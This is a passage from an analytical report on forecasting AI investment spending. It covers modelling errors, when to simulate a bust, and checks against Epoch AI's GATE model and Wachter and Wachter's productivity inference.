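The lag is much smaller for software. Davidson assumed that growth in software R&D spending would rise only from 20% to 25%, and the field is young enough that a few years of new spending outweigh earlier spending. By the same method, cumulative software R&D would be growing at 23% after five years.

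Chips have improved faster than the table's first years imply. Epoch AI estimates that inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or 40% as an instantaneous rate. This is only weak evidence against the lag. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years that include one big change in chip generation can't establish a trend, and the research behind those chips began before the surge.

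If the surge lasts only three more years, most of its early effect on computing will come from the number of chips companies buy. Much of the benefit of extra chip research would come after spending had peaked.

### Common errors

One error is to treat a peak growth rate as a sustained one. It usually shows when projected spending passes the ceiling within two or three years. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power grew sixfold in 2023. Extending that rate for two more years would have predicted a further 36-fold increase, but the actual increase over those two years was about sixfold.

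Growth measured from a tiny base can be misleadingly high, and moving the starting year exposes this. Apollo's growth rate of 1,209% a year drops to 154% if the three years start in fiscal 1962, and to 69% if they start in 1963. AI chips had a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, at 2025 prices. Spending tripled in 2024 and grew 63% in 2025, so the 2025 rate is the safer guide to future growth.

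A modeller can overestimate spending by entering a yearly growth rate as an instantaneous one. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives growth of 70% a year, which is an instantaneous rate of 53%. If that trend continued, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026. Entering 70% as the instantaneous rate would give about $910 billion, because spending would double every year. A modeller can check for this error by dividing the second simulated year's spending by the first year's, which should give 1.7.

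Mixing shares of American GDP with shares of world output gives the wrong duration. Davidson's 10% ceiling is a share of world output, and the five companies' spending is about 0.6% of world output. At 22% annual growth, their spending takes 14.8 years to reach that ceiling. Using their share of American GDP instead gives 7.5 years, about half the right answer. Converting the ceiling into dollars makes the mistake obvious, since 10% of American GDP is about $3 trillion and 10% of world output is about four times as much.

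**Higher prices can make a spending forecast overestimate the number of chips.** Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that in April 2026, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending for the year to higher component prices. Microsoft has since cut the plan, but a model that converted all $190 billion into computing at earlier prices would have included too many chips. Memory is harder to adjust for. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that $20 billion bought more memory, so subtracting all of it as inflation would be wrong. The best test is to compare the computing in the model with estimates of the chips sold.

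**A model can mistakenly add a new surge to spending that is already surging.** The sign of this error is growth that speeds up after the first simulated year for no stated reason. If a model started with 54% growth and added 22 percentage points at wake-up, spending would rise from 2.4% to 10% of GDP in under two years. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing computing power even faster would require dramatic economic changes. A modeller who expects such changes, perhaps because governments start paying, should put them in a separate scenario and say where the money comes from.

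### When to model a bust

A forecast that ends in 2028 probably doesn't need to include a bust. One that runs well past the expected peak should include the possibility, because spending in all five private booms fell by more than half within three years. None of those booms offers a precedent for holding spending at its ceiling for a decade. The record probably exaggerates the danger, since people are more likely to remember booms that ended badly, so only some runs of the model should include a bust.

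The trigger should be financial. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment cycle turns, and investment falls, once the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A model that calculates AI revenue can apply this rule directly, and a simpler model can compare the growth of spending with the growth of revenue. For example, Fitzgerald reports that Amazon believes its cloud revenue can grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year is an instantaneous rate of about 34%. If every company's AI revenue grew that fast, spending growth at an instantaneous rate of 30% would not strain their finances further, but a rate of 54% would raise spending relative to revenue by half in two years.

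Rising interest rates are a poor signal that an investment surge is ending. Odlyzko found that during Britain's railway mania of the 1860s, short-term rates rose several times to levels that hurt ordinary businesses, but the mania kept growing. Financiers could afford the high rates because they were paying with other people's money. Share prices are not much better as a signal, since British railway shares in the 1840s peaked two years before spending did.

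By late 2026 the financial signs were mixed. Twelve-month free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $151 billion to $62 billion in one quarter, by Fitzgerald's count, and another fall of that size would make it negative. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's had warned in July that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. But a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing for the leading AI companies, and Amazon told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan." These signs justify including a possible bust in the forecast from 2028 onward, but not in 2027.

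Past private booms suggest that spending would fall by 50–70% over three years. A fall of 50–60% fits AI better, because companies must keep replacing their chips. Suppose spending grows at 30% a year until 2029 and then falls by 55% by 2032. Yearly spending in 2032 would be 59% lower than if it had grown with the economy after 2029, but total spending from 2027 to 2032 would be only 25% lower, at about $7.6 trillion instead of $10.2 trillion. AI progress depends partly on accumulated research and on chips that companies already own, so a bust would slow it much less than the fall in yearly spending suggests.

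The chance of a bust should also depend on what AI can do in the model when spending peaks. If AI can do a large share of the economy's work and companies are paying for that work, revenue could cover the spending. If full automation is still ten years away in 2029, investors would have to keep funding the spending for longer than they did in any of the private booms.

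## Checking the result against models that use no precedent

A forecast built from past surges depends on which surges the forecaster picked, so it helps to compare the forecast with estimates that use no precedent. Two models relate AI spending to expected returns. *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how much the world should invest in AI to maximize consumption over time. Wachter and Wachter start with what companies are spending and infer how productive AI must become to justify it.

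### GATE's cost equation

GATE has a single planner, and no companies or lenders. The planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research. More computing lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output later. The planner discounts the future at 5% a year and invests in AI until another dollar would do more good as consumption today.

Nothing ties spending growth to a historical rate. Adjustment costs, the extra cost per unit of expanding quickly, slow the buildout instead:

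I = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]

Here I is total spending on new computing, and i is what the same computing would have cost without any hurry. Q is the existing stock of computing, H is the computing a dollar buys, a is a timescale in years, and χ is an exponent that sets how steeply costs rise. If x is the computing added per year as a share of the stock, each unit costs

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

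times the frictionless price. The default exponent is 4. The default timescale is 2 years, because building a chip factory and starting production takes 1.6 to 2.2 years. Adding 50% of the stock in a year makes ax equal to 1, so each unit costs (2^4 − 1)/4 = 3.75 times the frictionless price.

| Computing added in a year, share of stock | Average cost per unit, multiple of frictionless price | Cost of the last unit |
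|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

The planner weighs the benefit of more computing against the values in the last column, which equal (1 + ax)^3 at the default settings. GATE also assumes that the stock loses 30% a year to failures and obsolescence. Replacing that 30% alone costs 2.3 times the frictionless price.

The paper's illustration doesn't match its equation. With a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, the illustration shows about 70% of the money lost to adjustment costs when yearly investment equals the value of the stock. The equation gives about 27%, so the 70% seems to be the part that isn't lost.

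With such steep costs, spending can also grow much faster than computing. At GATE's starting values, spending 50 times as much adds computing only 3.3 times as fast.

### The spending GATE recommends

The planner still invests a very large share of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reported that investment in computing might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. With default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI development. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure for 2025 of $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, which is about 65 times what the five hyperscalers spent that year.

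The sum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth trillions. The planner also knows in advance that enough computing will automate every task, and no real investor knows that.

Potlogea and Ho tested two explanations for why actual spending is so much lower. One is that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research. Adding this to the model barely changed investment in 2025. The other is that investors don't know how far automation will go. When the planner also assigned a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above anything observed. They suggested other reasons, including fear of regulation or punitive taxes, the cost of automating physical work,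 and conformism among investors. But they conceded that they couldn't identify the main cause, and that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see.

They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak because the gap between the model and reality itself needs explaining. Epoch AI itself advised against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. The model's documentation also warns that odd results can come from the optimiser failing to find the best path, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply.

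In a later essay, Epoch AI called the $25 trillion result dubious and explained investors' caution more simply. A thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns disappointed, so investors expand perhaps tenfold, see what they earn, and decide again. Each step also takes longer than the last. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of waiting.

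OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2-fold (120%) a year at the time, and on that trend would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035, lowering average growth to a little over 50% a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in OpenAI's computing spending at threefold a year.

### Testing the defaults

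The same collection estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, an instantaneous rate of 96%. Under GATE's default settings, each unit would cost about 9 times the frictionless price at that growth rate, or 15 times if companies also had to replace 30% of the stock.

GATE bases its frictionless price on Nvidia's H100 chip, at $30,000 to $40,000. Fifteen times that is at least $450,000 a chip. Epoch AI values every H100 at $25,000 in its estimates of chip sales, even though sales rose from about 6,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The $25,000 is an assumed average, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 15. Buildings and power add to the cost of each chip, but not enough to close the gap.

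GATE's starting values hide the problem because the overestimated cost and the underestimated stock happen to cancel out. With $200 billion of yearly spending and a stock that can perform 10^28 operations a year, the equation gives 2.7-fold growth, almost exactly the observed rate. But that stock is a tenth of an outside estimate cited in the paper, because the paper assumes that most existing chips aren't available for AI. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, the AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2024 alone could perform about 10^29 operations a year. With a stock of that size, the same $200 billion would have raised capacity by only 24% a year.

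The result is also very sensitive to settings that users can choose in GATE. The observed growth would cost 2.8 times the frictionless price at the mildest permitted values (an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year) and over 300 times that price at the harshest (an exponent of 5 and a timescale of four years). If the true multiple were 2 and the exponent were 4, the timescale would have to be about five months.

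GATE's defaults could still be right for later years, when expansion will depend on new chip factories rather than converted ones. Until then, a modeller should use measured growth in computing instead of GATE's default costs.

### What company spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume the standard rule that companies invest until the last dollar just earns the return investors require. In their model, an industry's output is z^(1−α)K^α, where z is its productivity, K is its capital and α is one third. The amount of capital companies want is then proportional to the productivity they expect, so we can infer from a jump in investment how large a jump in productivity managers believe has happened.

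The calculation needs only a few steps:

1. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. Suppose productivity rises by a factor m just before 2024. Companies expand their capital to m times its old level in the first year, while replacing what wears out.
3. In each of the next three years they replace 25% of the larger stock.
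4. Total spending over the four years is 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m). Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion spent or forecast for 2024–27 gives m = 2.7.

The return investors require drops out of the calculation, so an error in it doesn't affect the result, but errors in other inputs do. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast when the paper came out in June 2026. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the factor would be 2.4. But if $100 billion a year went to things unrelated to AI, the factor would be 5.8, because AI's capital would have started from a much smaller base.

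### Three scenarios to 2030

The model then allows for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50%. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest uncertainty and did not base it on evidence. The growth rates in the last column compare spending in 2031 with the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. In the simplest version of the model, companies in 2031 only replace worn-out capital.

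| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Added to GDP by AI | Yearly spending from 2031 ($ billion) | Spending growth per year, 2027–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 441 | −20% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 1,186 | 2% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 3,192 | 31% |

In the moderate scenario, spending ends up 60% below its 2027 level even though investors were right about AI, because once companies have the capital they want, they only have to maintain it. The fall is within the 50–70% range that past private booms suggest, so a fall of that size wouldn't prove that investors were mistaken.

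The probability-weighted average for spending in 2031 is about $1.5 trillion, or growth of only 8% a year from 2027. Only the singularity scenario comes close to the 35% annual growth in the precedent-based example. Spending would then reach about 9% of American GDP. If AI had also made the economy 58% larger, the share would be between 5% and 6%, below the British railway peak of 7.3%.

The model is less useful for the path in between. Standard adjustment costs imply that investment rises most at first and then slows, but AI spending growth sped up from 2024 to 2026. Wachter and Wachter therefore assumed instead that from 2029 companies close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. Neither their model nor GATE, whose planner jumps straight to a huge budget, explains why a surge takes several years to build up.

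### The overinvestment objection

British railway and American telecom companies also invested as if large returns were coming, and many of their investors lost money. Spending shows what managers believe, and a whole industry can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept this, writing that if the productivity gains don't arrive, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

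The paper also considers whether companies might overinvest because each is building for a market that only one of them can win. It addresses this by repeating the calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jump remains large, with factors of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the combined factor of 2.7 is by construction an average of the five companies' factors, weighted by their starting capital. The separate results therefore could not all have been small. They confirm that each company is spending heavily, which was already clear.

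Wachter and Wachter also argue that the true productivity jump could be larger than 2.7, because cautious managers may invest too little or companies protecting a monopoly may hold back capacity. That is possible, but in the private booms with known outcomes, the costly mistakes came mostly from investing too much.

The telecom boom is a simple test of the method. American carriers invested $347 billion from 1997 to 2000, after investing $55 billion in 1996. The same formula implies that productivity had jumped by 18% if their equipment lost 10% of its value a year, or by 33% if it lost 25%. Carriers then halved their spending, and many went bankrupt. The formula implies a productivity jump for any surge, so it can't be used to distinguish a justified surge from a bubble.

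### Where history comes back in

Both models use other historical evidence instead of past surges, much of it from quieter times. GATE's factory construction times come from 635 projects between 1990 and 2020. Its adjustment costs for ordinary capital draw on British data from 1970 to 2000, and its exponent for computing reflects a judgement that chips must be harder to expand than ordinary capital. Its 30% depreciation comes from failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in one American supercomputer, Titan, between 2012 and 2019. None of these sources covers an industry that was more than doubling its capital every year, which may be why the defaults fail the test above.

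Wachter and Wachter's calculation treats 2022 as a normal year and assumes future jumps will be as large as the first. It also depends on companies not destroying value overall, which we can judge only from what companies did in earlier booms. Their long-run estimate, a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030, comes from share prices in May 2026, so an overvalued stock market would raise it.

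A later section explicitly compares AI with past episodes of growth. Output per person rose 2.8-fold during the American railroad era of 1850 to 1910, and tenfold in Japan between 1945 and 1970. Productivity within the AI sector alone rises between 2.7-fold and 19.5-fold in five years, depending on the scenario. For the whole economy, even the singularity scenario adds less than 7% a year, compared with nearly 10% a year in postwar Japan. These comparisons suggest that such growth is conceivable, but they do not test the spending forecast because they measure output, not investment.

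### When the models and the precedents disagree

We can't use the models to determine how fast spending will grow in 2027. Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending and an estimate for 2027 as inputs, so those inputs determine whether their model matches the precedents. GATE's recommended budget had already failed as a forecast by 2025.

GATE is more informative about the ceiling. Its planner would invest 15–24% of world output in AI, while no private boom in the record passed 7.3% of one country's GDP. Most of the difference comes from the planner's certainty about automation and unlimited access to money, which real companies lack. A forecaster should therefore keep the ceiling from the precedents in most runs, and raise it only in runs where AI is already automating much of the economy and investors can see the revenue.

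In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, whether spending after 2027 falls by 60% or triples depends on whether AI becomes much more productive again, a factor that averages of past surges leave out. A takeoff model already simulates AI's progress, so it can make spending after 2027 depend on that progress instead of using the same path in every run. If progress stalls, spending should fall towards the cost of replacing old chips, even without a financial crisis. If AI keeps improving, the precedents still suggest a limit on how many years of fast growth lenders are likely to finance before the revenue arrives.
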